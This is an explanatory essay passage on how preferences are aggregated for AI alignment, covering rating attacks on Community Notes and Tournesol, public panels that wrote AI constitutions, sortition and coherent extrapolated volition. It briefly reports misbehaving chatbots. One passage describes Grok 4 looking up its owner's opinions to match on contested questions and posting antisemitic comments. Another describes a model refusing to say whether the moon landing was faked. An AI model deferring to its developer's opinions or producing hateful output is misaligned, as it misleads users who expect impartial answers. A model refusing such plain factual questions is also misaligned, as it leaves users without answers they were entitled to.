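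The June 2025 data covers about 1.15 million raters, so 5 percent would be about 58,000 accounts and 20 percent about 231,000. These figures are for simulated attackers who targeted every helpful note on one side and rated no more often than other raters. The average real note has about 71 ratings, so a group that concentrated on a few notes would presumably need far fewer members. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small, unusually polarised minority already supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings.

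The percentages also depend on invented opinions. Truong and colleagues matched the mix of helpful and unhelpful ratings in the real data, but many combinations of rater and note biases produce the same mix. They cite a finding that X published only 8.3 percent of submitted notes, after an average delay of 26 hours. The low publication rate fits their result on missed notes, but it could also mean that many of the submitted notes were poor.

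### Later changes and a proposed repair

Attackers can still target a note after it is published. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) describe how the Community Notes algorithm keeps re-evaluating notes as ratings arrive, so even an accurate note can disappear.

In November 2025, X announced a pilot of a new scoring method. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) attributes the pilot to criticism that notes appear too slowly. X also began letting AI accounts write notes in late 2025. Twenty-seven had enrolled by the time the R Street Institute published *AI Writers on Community Notes*, and humans rate their notes in the same way as everyone else's. AI writers can increase the supply of good notes, but coordinated raters can vote those down too.

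Goyal and colleagues propose adjusting each rater's weight based on their past ratings, after subtracting the effect of camp. Raters gain weight if their scores rise and fall with the estimated quality of the notes, and lose weight if they don't. In 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American election, the median rater's weight barely changed, while the bottom 1 percent fell to less than half their previous weight and the top 1 percent rose to at least 1.45 times theirs.

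To test the method, they formed 100 groups of real raters, each from one camp, and added ratings of zero from them to good notes on the other side. The table gives the typical shift in a targeted note's score, measured in standard deviations across all notes:

| Raters per group | Share of all raters | Shift with equal weights | Shift with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.30 | 0.29 |
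| 20 | 0.5% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 1.0% | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 80 | 1.9% | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Goyal and colleagues report the improvement as 8 to 39 percent, but they measure squared shifts, which makes it look larger. In unsquared units, it is 4 to 22 percent.

They don't claim that the method is strategyproof. As with Hao and Duan's weights for labellers, an attacker could earn a high weight honestly and then abuse it. This method also has no outside standard of quality, so a large enough group can change the estimated quality and therefore everybody's weight.

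Goyal and colleagues also ask who decides whose voice counts more. They answer that Community Notes is a way of pooling information, not an election, so giving more weight to accurate sources is normal. This answer is reasonable for a note that corrects a date, but weaker for a note about what context a reader needs, because people can disagree about that without anyone being inaccurate.

### Muted minorities and vetoes

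A cap limits honest extreme reports as well as dishonest ones. Suppose five doctors, all fully trusted on Tournesol, recognise that a video gives dangerous medical advice. If nobody else has rated it, they can lower its score by at most 0.5, which appears as −45 on the public scale. Lowering it to −90 would require at least 21 fully trusted users to agree. A higher *L* would give more influence to the doctors, but also to five trusted users with a grudge.

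Tournesol also favours consensus by using roughly the 20th percentile of the ratings instead of the median. Ignoring the penalty, if 75 of 100 equally trusted users give a video 2 and the other 25 give it −2, the median is 2 but the 20th percentile is −2. Any group with more than a fifth of the voting rights can therefore keep a video's score low, which makes it easier to lower a score than to raise one. Untrusted accounts alone can reach a fifth of the voting rights when fewer than 14 fully trusted users have rated the video, though the cap still limits how far they can change the score.

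Community Notes lets a camp of any size block a note. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes the simplest bridging rule, max-min agreement, which scores each statement by its lowest rate of agreement in any group. A statement supported by 95 percent of one group and 20 percent of another ranks below one supported by 25 percent of each. Panels that write rules for AI models have also used agreement across groups. Community Notes is less strict, since a note can pass with support from only a minority of a camp. But in the example with 900 and 100 raters, 86 members of the small camp can still block a note that the other 914 people find helpful.

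*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) cites a result from social choice theory, due to Moulin, that if some option must always be accepted, a group can veto at most a share of the options equal to its share of the population. A group of 10 percent could rule out a tenth of the options. Community Notes can give a small camp more veto power than this because it can always publish no note. Like the supermajority rules against sybils, it treats blocking a change as the safe result, which benefits the author of a misleading post.

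Vetoes also reduce overall welfare. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) finds that the strongest protection for minorities greatly lowers a standard measure of how well a result serves voters overall, and offers a family of rules that trade minority protection against welfare. On X, the loss falls on readers of divisive posts. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) analyses 1.9 million notes, with data on political positions in 13 countries, and concludes that the algorithm does too little about the content that divides people most.

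The algorithm places raters on a single scale, which normally reflects the largest division among them, and only camps that this scale separates have a veto. Truong and colleagues mention race, gender, age and social class as other sources of bias that one number may not capture. If a religious minority has members on both sides of the political divide, the scale doesn't separate them from other raters. Their objections to a note then count as ordinary low ratings, and a large majority can outweigh them, as under the average rule.

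## Public panels that write rules for AI models

Tournesol and Community Notes accept volunteers and limit how much any group can change a result. An AI company can avoid crowds of fake accounts by choosing a panel itself and asking the members how its models should behave. But this lets the organisation with the most at stake in the answer choose the members.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot. They used Constitutional AI, a training method in which the developer writes a constitution, or list of principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and trains a model to prefer answers that fit it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the choices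 labellers make in RLHF.

Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 participants for *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) through the survey company PureSpectrum, to get a sample that matched American adults by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race because PureSpectrum's tools didn't allow it. Participants had to report that they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months.

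The researchers added these screening questions because pilot runs without them attracted more spam. They assumed the screening would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But 42 percent had not, and many of those who had heard of it would not have both read and talked about generative AI.

Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

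### From statements to a constitution

The researchers removed about three quarters of the statements, leaving 275. They cut statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, offensive or irrelevant, and any they could not understand. Relevance was partly a matter of judgement. For example, they cut "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything, but that reason would not apply to a model that can send email.

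They then scored each statement by its support across opposed groups, much like the bridging rules in the previous section. Software used participants' votes to sort them into two opinion groups of 708 and 386 people (1,094 in total, more than the 1,002 participants reported). A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agreed, the score was 0.72. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, slightly above the median score of 0.70.

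The cut-off was much stricter than a majority, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule. A statement equally popular in both groups needed the support of just over 85 percent of each. If everyone had voted on every statement, 107 members of the smaller group could have blocked one that all the other participants supported. The paper's criticism is fairer when applied to people with unusual needs. A rule that mattered greatly to a few participants had no chance if the rest passed on it, because a pass did not count as agreement and the votes didn't record how strongly anyone felt.

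With such a high cut-off, a modest change in membership can decide whether a rule gets in. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in each opinion group 88 percent of the people who passed the screening support a rule, compared with 75 percent of those who failed. The rule scores 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77 and enters the constitution. If the people who failed had been included and made up 42 percent of each group, support would have been about 82.5 percent and the score 0.68, too low for the rule to enter. The real effect of the screening is unknown.

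Participants had some reason to vote strategically because, according to the instructions, the researchers would use the rules to direct a chatbot's behaviour. The constitution had room for only some statements, so voting against acceptable ones could help a favourite. Participants could also gain influence by voting like the smaller group on other questions. If the software then placed them in that group, their vote would be one of up to 386 instead of one of up to 708. With so many voters, though, one person had little to gain from either tactic.

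The researchers also decided how much weight each idea would carry by merging similar statements, so that an idea would not count for more just because several people had submitted it. Anthropic's own constitution, by contrast, uses the word "harmless" six times. The researchers then reworded the statements as instructions to the model, changing as little as they could.

### How the trained model differed

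Huang, Liao and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The constitutions shared roughly half their concepts. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often encouraged good behaviour than discouraged bad behaviour.

The public model and the model trained on Anthropic's list did about equally well on general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 percent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful, though the public model did slightly worse on harmlessness.

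On a test built from opinion surveys, the public model matched the political opinions of every group of Americans, from very conservative to very liberal, 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the other model did. The researchers think the reason is that it more often declined to give an opinion, probably because its constitution stressed impartiality. But it was more willing to answer factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

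These differences fit the two constitutions, but the researchers had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its principles. Without one, even a panel that represents the public well can't be sure that its rules had the effect it wanted.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies with about 1,000 people in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) and acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect a broad range of perspectives. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a fuller study with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

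OpenAI selected prompts on which people might reasonably want different answers, and showed participants four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers and explained their choices. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, so if OpenAI counted every ranking equally, some people had four times as much influence as others.

To find out where participants disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the document. Participants agreed with these rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

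The 80 percent figure partly reflects the model that did the ranking. OpenAI says the Model Spec leaves room for interpretation and that another model might read it differently. The ranking model had also been trained on human preference data. If this made it favour answers people tend to like, the figure overstates how well the document itself matches participants' views.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher could pick up subtler points, such as how a chatbot should treat indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not have read the answers of a much larger panel.

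The proposals then went to an internal review, which weighed them against OpenAI's safety policy, its product plans and risks such as mass manipulation. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the project, describes what happened to three of the participants' preferences:

- **Political content for a broad audience.** OpenAI adopted a clarification that the existing permission applies whatever the topic, politician or party.
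- **Political content tailored to particular people.** Many participants wanted more of this, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of political targeting on a large scale.
- **Erotica for consenting adults.** A large share of participants supported this, and OpenAI said that it fitted the company's earlier intentions. It deferred the change because it wanted to do more research and product work first.

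The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes the political clarification. It allows a model to write a persuasive speech for a candidate, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. That version still restricts erotica, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said two weeks earlier that ChatGPT would eventually allow it for verified adults, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025).

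OpenAI had good reason not to adopt every popular proposal. It notes that participants judged each case in isolation, and someone who likes a tailored political message in one conversation may not have considered what would happen if a campaign sent millions of them. Still, the panel only advised OpenAI. The company did not ask participants whether they approved of the final wording, and it says it is less likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules. Because the last step is a discussion inside the company, there is no fixed aggregation rule to test for strategyproofness.

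In March 2026, OpenAI said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in public feedback mechanisms such as collective alignment.

### Who chose the members

In both projects, the organisers made several choices about membership that could have changed the result:

| Choice | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's collective alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Population | American adults | People in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States |
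| Condition for taking part | Had read about and discussed generative AI | Could read English |
| Demographic spread | Matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not race | A range of ages, genders, races, education levels and AI use |
| Influence of each participant | More votes for people who stayed longer | Rankings on 5 to 20 prompts |

Researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project made the choices in the first project, except that PureSpectrum's tools limited balancing by race. OpenAI made the choices in the second.

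The share of participants from each country can greatly affect a panel's result. Suppose 70 percent of Americans on OpenAI's panel favour a change and 40 percent of everyone else does. If a third of the panel is American, overall support is 50 percent. If Americans have the same share of the panel as of the world's population, about 4 percent, support falls to 41 percent. Neither figure is obviously correct. A company might reasonably give more weight to countries where more people use its products, but this would reduce the influence of people the products affect in other ways.

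All of these choices have plausible reasons, such as preventing spam or limiting translation costs, and neither project shows signs that its organisers wanted a particular answer. But an organiser who did want one could make the same choices and give the same reasons.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, 54 of its 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked which side it supported, and on his first attempt it searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed that it also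 looked up his views when a reporter asked whether people should colonise Mars.

The searches show that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions, but not that it always adopted them. If it had, Musk would have been a dictator on those questions in the sense of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when users asked "What do you think?", Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own but that xAI had built it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said and tried to match that. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports that xAI called this undesirable for a "truth-seeking AI" and promised to fix the underlying model. Meanwhile, xAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, to instruct Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated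 beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

According to xAI, nobody decided that only Musk's views should count. An accident would not be manipulation in Baum's sense, even if it produced the same answers. The quick correction and the lack of an official instruction to follow Musk support xAI's account, but outsiders could not inspect how the company had trained the model.

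xAI had deliberately changed Grok's behaviour only days earlier. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend the company told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI may not have wanted those posts, but it did choose the instruction.

Users discovered the searches for Musk's views because Grok 4 displays the steps it takes before answering. If training had given the model the same opinions directly, users would have had no searches to find. The new prompt leaves open whose values the model should follow, because a model's "own analysis" still depends on its training, and therefore on the people who chose the data and judged its answers.

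### Selection by lot

A company can choose panel members at random to show that it has not picked people likely to agree with it. Governments already do this for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people meet to discuss a public question. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 40 organisations were running them in over 25 countries. Two Irish assemblies led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion.

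Selection by lot, or sortition, usually has three steps:

1. The organiser invites thousands of randomly chosen people.
2. Those who accept form a pool of volunteers and report characteristics such as age, gender and education.
3. An algorithm draws a panel from the pool that meets the organiser's quotas. For example, a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.

The quotas are necessary because some groups, such as university graduates, accept invitations more often than others. But quotas make volunteers' chances of selection unequal. Suppose 90 graduates and 10 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of ten, and the organiser wants five of each. Each graduate then has a 5.6 percent chance and each non-graduate a 50 percent chance.

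With several quotas at once, even finding a valid panel can be hard. Older algorithms picked people one at a time and avoided anyone who seemed likely to make the quotas harder to meet later, which left some volunteers with almost no chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, instead looks for the fairest lottery over whole panels. It makes the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. There are usually far too many valid panels to list, so it starts with a few, finds the fairest lottery over them, and adds the panel that would improve the lottery most. It repeats this until no other panel would help, then draws a panel at random from the lottery.

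The researchers compared LEXIMIN with an older algorithm on data from ten real assemblies. The largest had 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, so the average chance of selection was 6.4 percent. The older algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03 percent or less, while the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was 2.6 percent. LEXIMIN was substantially fairer in nine of the ten assemblies.

The public can also check that the draw is honest. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, describe a method in which the organiser publishes a list of panels, usually 1,000, without naming their members, and then picks one panel in a live lottery. A volunteer who appears on 47 of 1,000 panels has a 4.7 percent chance of being selected.

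### Claiming a scarce category

Quotas give volunteers a reason to lie about themselves. In the example with 90 graduates, a graduate who claims not to have a degree becomes one of 11 people competing for five places. Her chance of selection rises from 5.6 to 45.5 percent.

The gain can be even larger when quotas overlap. Suppose 100 people volunteer for a panel of two, which must have exactly one rural resident and exactly one person without a degree. The volunteers are 88 urban graduates, 6 rural graduates and 6 urban non-graduates. Every valid panel pairs a rural graduate with an urban non-graduate, so each of those 12 people has a one in six chance of being selected, and the urban graduates have no chance.

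Now one urban graduate claims to be a rural resident without a degree. On paper she meets both quotas alone, so the organiser can pair her with any of the other 87 urban graduates. Those 87 can get a place only if she has one. To raise their chances, LEXIMIN gives the panels that include her a combined probability of 87/93, or 93.5 percent. Everyone else has a chance of 1/93. But every panel that includes her actually consists of two urban graduates, so both quotas fail 93.5 percent of the time.

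Baharav and Flanigan report that an earlier study by Flanigan and others found the same weakness in theory and in practice. Under LEXIMIN, volunteers could sometimes guarantee themselves a place by misstating their characteristics. The algorithm raises the lowest chances of selection as far as possible, regardless of how high the highest chances become. The earlier study proposed an objective called Minimax, which minimizes the highest chance. This gives volunteers the least to gain by lying, but often leaves many honest people with no chance of selection.

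As a compromise, Baharav and Flanigan propose Goldilocks, which minimises

*highest chance* / *average chance* + *average chance* / *lowest chance*.

A more recent algorithm, MAXENTROPY, comes from de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*. It gives every valid panel the same probability. An organiser could in principle get the same result by drawing a random group, checking it against the quotas and starting again until one passed. In the example there are 36 valid panels without the false claimant and 87 with her, so she has a chance of 87/123. The four methods give these chances:

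| Method | False claimant | Each of the 12 others who help to meet a quota | Each of the other 87 urban graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEXIMIN | 93.5% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Minimax | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0.2% |
| Goldilocks | 18.7% | 13.6% | 0.2% |
| MAXENTROPY | 70.7% | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The lie helps her under every method here, since an honest report would have given her no chance. The theoretical guarantees are better when the pool contains many people with each combination of characteristics. Baharav and Flanigan prove that under Goldilocks, a group of *c* liars can then raise a member's chance by at most an amount proportional to √*c* / *n*, where *n* is the number of volunteers. Doubling the pool halves this limit, so organisers can protect a panel by inviting more people. On data from real assemblies, Goldilocks kept the lowest chance of selection almost as high as possible while keeping the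 highest chance almost as low as possible.

De Azevedo and Gölz also prove that, as the pool grows, the limit on what liars can gain under MAXENTROPY shrinks about as fast as possible. Their algorithm could draw panels for 78 of 86 real selection problems, failing only on those with unusually many quotas. They add that it is harder for an outsider to know whom to bribe, because the algorithm's choice of panel is as unpredictable as the quotas allow.

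These results show what volunteers could gain by lying, but not how many of them lie. Baharav and Flanigan assume that liars know the algorithm and everyone else in the pool, and that lying has no downside for them, which they admit may seem extremely pessimistic. Organisers can check a volunteer's age or address against documents, but claims about political views are much harder to check.

### What the organiser still chooses

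A lottery stops an organiser from picking individual panel members, but the organiser still chooses the population and the quotas. Under MAXENTROPY, once the quotas are fixed, they determine every volunteer's chance of selection. De Azevedo and Gölz see this lack of discretion as an advantage, but it makes the choice of quotas more important.

Suppose 40 percent of a country's population distrusts AI companies, but only 20 percent of the volunteers do. If the quotas cover only age and gender, and distrust is unrelated to either, a panel of 100 will have about 20 distrustful members. A quota for distrust would raise that to 40. A company that preferred a friendly panel could leave that quota out, and the draw itself would still be fair. But including the quota gives volunteers a reason to falsely claim distrust. In a pool of 1,000, the 200 people who report distrust would each have a 20 percent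 chance of a place, compared with 7.5 percent for the other 800.

De Azevedo and Gölz tested what happens to characteristics that have no quotas. They removed one category, such as age, from the quotas and checked how often the resulting panels still met that category's quotas by chance. Panels chosen by MAXENTROPY met them more often than panels chosen by algorithms like LEXIMIN, which never met them for a fair fraction of the characteristics. The choice of algorithm therefore also affects groups that the organiser has not thought to protect.

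Choosing the panelists by lottery would have changed little else about the two AI projects. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project could still have limited their panel to Americans who follow news about AI, and they would still have decided which statements were relevant and how many to keep. OpenAI would still have chosen the prompts, and its internal review would still have decided which of the panel's preferences to adopt. A lottery can't determine which population to draw from, because that choice requires a principle about who ought to count.

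## Coherent extrapolated volition: whose wishes are included

One simple principle is that everyone alive should count. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied it to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Such an AI could permanently reshape the world, and he didn't trust himself or any other programmer to write its goals. He proposed that it work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act where those wishes agree.

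A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew this, he would want box B. Fred's wish to kill Steve might require a longer extrapolation. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his plan once his hatred faded, the system would not count the killing as something he wants.

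The system would do this for everybody, allowing for how people would influence one another as they matured, and then look for coherence. Wishes cohere when many people hold them firmly and few strongly object, so a weak, confused preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10 percent. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. But he came to doubt that such rules belonged in the first version, because they could make it too hard to replace that version with something better. The first version's main job would be to find out what procedure people would want in its place. If humanity had no coherent wishes, the system should shut down safely.

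Nobody knows how to build such a system. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work, calls it far too difficult a goal for anyone's first advanced AI. The entry suggests that rival developers could agree in advance to make it the goal for a later AI, after a simpler one has dealt with the immediate dangers.

The extrapolation base is the set of individuals whose idealised wishes the system combines. Its members would not vote; the AI would model their minds directly, so they would gain nothing by lying about what they want. Baum therefore suggests that such a system may escape attempts to manipulate people's current values but face other kinds of manipulation. The most obvious is changing who is in the base.

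### Reasons to include everyone alive

Yudkowsky's first reason is fairness. The programmers of a superintelligence are ordinary people who happen to have the job, and he sees no reason their wishes should count more than anyone else's.

He also wants to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI. He imagines that al-Qaeda's programmers are about to build a superintelligence and are willing to take advice. Telling them to adopt American values would be useless, but they might agree to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world, because they expect wiser people to embrace Islam. Al-Qaeda's programmers would give an American programmer the same advice, since he would never agree to extrapolate only Muslims. Each side can recommend including everyone without relying on values that the other rejects.

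Arbital adds that "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option people can expect one another to choose without negotiating. If Alice wants the AI to follow her wishes and Bob wants it to follow his, neither has much to offer Carol, who would rather have a share herself.

A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that any base is so obvious. The designers could give equal weight to every living person, to every creature whose wishes a system could extrapolate, or to everyone who has ever lived. They could also weight people by their current influence, or count the future generations who would have existed. The commenter points out that equal weights would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. A plan meant only to prevent conflict would give each of them enough influence to make cooperation worthwhile. This is a good objection to treating fairness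 and peace as one argument. Equal weights would give a president with a nuclear arsenal one eight-billionth of the say, which may be fair but would give the president little reason to cooperate.

### A smaller base

One of Yudkowsky's correspondents suggested that a rare group might have a better vision than humanity as a whole, and that most people might come to share it once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky answered that his proposal is already based on what people would want if they were wiser, so if most people would come to share the group's vision, extrapolating everyone will produce it too. He argued that programmers who instead picked the wise by their own criteria would be taking over the world by proxy. He also asked why, if even the best people need extrapolating before anyone can trust them, the programmers shouldn't extrapolate everyone.

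This answer relies on the extrapolation working well. If the system can improve people's wishes only a little, the result will stay close to their current wishes, and a kinder base would give a kinder result. A small base would also be easier to model and would probably contain less disagreement. But if the designers chose the winners of scientific Nobel Prizes, the winners' agreement might come from similar lives rather than wisdom, and a talent for physics is weak evidence of concern for others.

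The best case for selecting whose wishes to include is a possibility that Yudkowsky himself raises. Perhaps only 20 percent of people would care about others even after extrapolation. The other 80 percent could vote to disenfranchise the 20 percent, or to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture conscious beings. He calls this "a real possibility" but refuses to exclude anyone in advance. He would allow a Last Judge, one person who looks at the outcome and can only approve it or stop the project.

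Arbital proposes a longer check for the same problem:

1. The system extrapolates everyone alive.
2. It separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions. Their combined volition can approve or reject the first result but not edit it.
3. If they reject it, the system extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's thinking that would ignore other people's wishes if it had the power to.
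4. The contributors' volition approves or rejects the new result. If it rejects this one too, the system shuts down.

The third step excludes wishes because of their content, as an organiser does when removing the low reports from an average. Arbital's defence is that people who think it acceptable to act without regard for others can't consistently complain when others disregard them. This reason is principled, and the designers can state it before they know whom it will exclude. But the check gives the project's sponsors a veto that nobody else has.

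A veto conveys little information, which Yudkowsky measures in bits. Choosing among *k* results gives the chooser log₂ *k* bits of influence. He would let programmers try up to three definitions of humanity's wishes, which gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Sixteen tries would give them 4 bits, and he would regard searching through that many for a result they liked as gerrymandering. But the number of bits understates what is at stake, because a single bit can decide between two completely different futures.

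### Everyone affected, or everyone subject to the decision

Baum describes two principles from democratic theory that could settle who belongs in the base. Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. People invoke it to argue for democracy across national borders. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone who is subject to the decisions should have a say. Baum gives the example of women's suffrage, since women had to live under laws they had no part in choosing.

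A superintelligence that acted worldwide would affect every living person and make most of them subject to its decisions, so both principles support including all of humanity. The principles may differ over animals. Decisions about farming affect pigs, but it is less clear that a creature unable to understand a rule is subject to it in the relevant sense.

The case for including animals is that they would otherwise depend on human kindness. Yudkowsky lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among practices that later generations might see as crimes. If it is a crime, counting only human wishes would leave the judgment to the species that committed it. Baum cites a 2023 paper by Moret that proposes a "sentientist" version of coherent extrapolated volition, which takes sentient non-humans into account.

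Arbital gives three arguments against including other mammals. Including them could be a mistake that would be hard to undo, whereas humans can extend the base later if they would want to on reflection. Extrapolated animals might also have alarming wishes, such as to rule over other animals and make them suffer. Finally, people who care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them, and those who don't care may think it unfair for animals to get extra votes. Arbital concedes that the first two arguments would equally justify extrapolating only the project's contributors, who could also extend the base later and might be alarmed by what other people want. The case for excluding animals therefore depends mainly on the third argument, which rests on the fact that animals don't sponsor AI projects, tolerate them or get angry about them. This explains why it is politically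 safe to leave animals out, but doesn't show that doing so is just.

The dead can't protest either, and Arbital leaves them out for the same reason. It does include small children, people in uncontacted tribes and any cryonics patients doctors could revive. They have no more power to object than the dead, but they will live in the future that the AI shapes, and it seems worse to ignore them. It also isn't clear what extrapolating a baby means. Yudkowsky worries that starting only from a baby's own psychology might produce a strange "super-infant" instead of an adult human, because the expectation that babies will grow up comes from their genes and their parents.

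The system's decisions will affect future people more than anyone else, and there may be trillions of them. But the system can't simply count them in advance, because who will be born depends on what it decides. If it chooses a future with ten billion musicians, their wishes will seem to support that choice. The living could still give weight to their descendants' interests, as many already do.

### A group that votes on its own membership

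Yudkowsky wants humanity to decide later whether to admit chimpanzees. The result depends on who votes, as it did when men voted on whether women could vote. Suppose a base contains 100 humans and, after extrapolation, 60 would keep animals out and 40 would let them in, so the majority keeps them out. If the base also included 30 animals from the start, and all of them wanted to stay, the vote would be 70 to 60 in the animals' favour. Each base approves of its own membership, so we can't use that approval to tell which base is right.

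Yudkowsky accepts that different starting points may lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard. He doesn't mind this, provided the results are good to live with. He prefers to start with a collective system because he thinks some mistakes are easier to reverse than others. A collective system could decide to give every individual separate control over their own affairs, but a system built from separate individuals would have no way to make a collective decision. By the same reasoning, it is better to start with a small base that can grow than a large one that can't shrink, although a small base grows only if its members are generous to outsiders.

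### Solid majorities and credible threats

Even if everyone agreed on the base, the aggregation rule could give a few members far more influence than the rest. In the forum post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg considers an AI that always chooses any option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. Suppose 51 percent of people agree about everything and would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49 percent suffer. The AI would make the minority suffer as much as possible. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cares would not bother to persecute half the population because doing so risks a civil war, but a powerful enough AI would remove that risk.

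Bargaining could protect the minority. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a person who is unsure which ethical theory is right could use a "parliament" in which delegates for each theory negotiate over what the person should do. In Yudkowsky's later adaptation, each person has a delegate, and delegates who care intensely about one issue can give way on others to win it. If talks fail, a random delegate decides everything. This gives the majority a reason to compromise, because the minority would have a 49 percent chance of deciding.

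This makes hatred a source of power. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want everyone else to live in a hell that is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 and the other 99 percent of people agree on what it looks like, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to each of them. They would do better to accept a future worth nothing to them, so they could end up giving the 1 percent all of the world's resources in return for not being tortured. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital page, Yudkowsky credited Cederborg with this point and agreed that it was reason enough not to use the lottery as a starting point.

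Bostrom's original parliament was less exposed to this problem, because a person's ethical theories seldom favor hurting one another. Among billions of people, though, some certainly want to hurt others. Cederborg also rejects allowing only options that make nobody worse off. In such a large group, every possible action, including doing nothing, makes somebody worse off, so the delegates would have nothing to vote on.

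### One person against eight billion

A system could add up everyone's preferences instead of letting delegates bargain. A utility function gives each option a number for how much a person wants it. These numbers have no natural unit, since doubling them all would not change any of the person's choices. The system therefore has to put different people's utilities on a common scale before adding them.

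Variance rescaling stretches or shrinks each person's numbers until they all have the same variance across the options, say 1. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe methods that try to give everyone an "equal say" in this way, and note that they mostly prevent anyone from dominating through very strong preferences. Cederborg found an exception, using the example of Bob, who wants exactly one option and is indifferent among all the others.

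Suppose there are *N* options, and Bob gives his favourite a 1 and the rest a 0. His mean is 1/*N* and his variance is (*N* − 1)/*N*². To bring the variance to 1, the system divides his numbers by √(*N* − 1)/*N*. His favourite then leads every other option by

*N* / √(*N* − 1) ≈ √*N*.

If a person's utilities are spread evenly from worst to best over a width *w*, their variance is *w*²/12. Rescaling them to a variance of 1 makes the width √12, so the person's best option ends up about 3.46 ahead of their worst, however strongly they feel.

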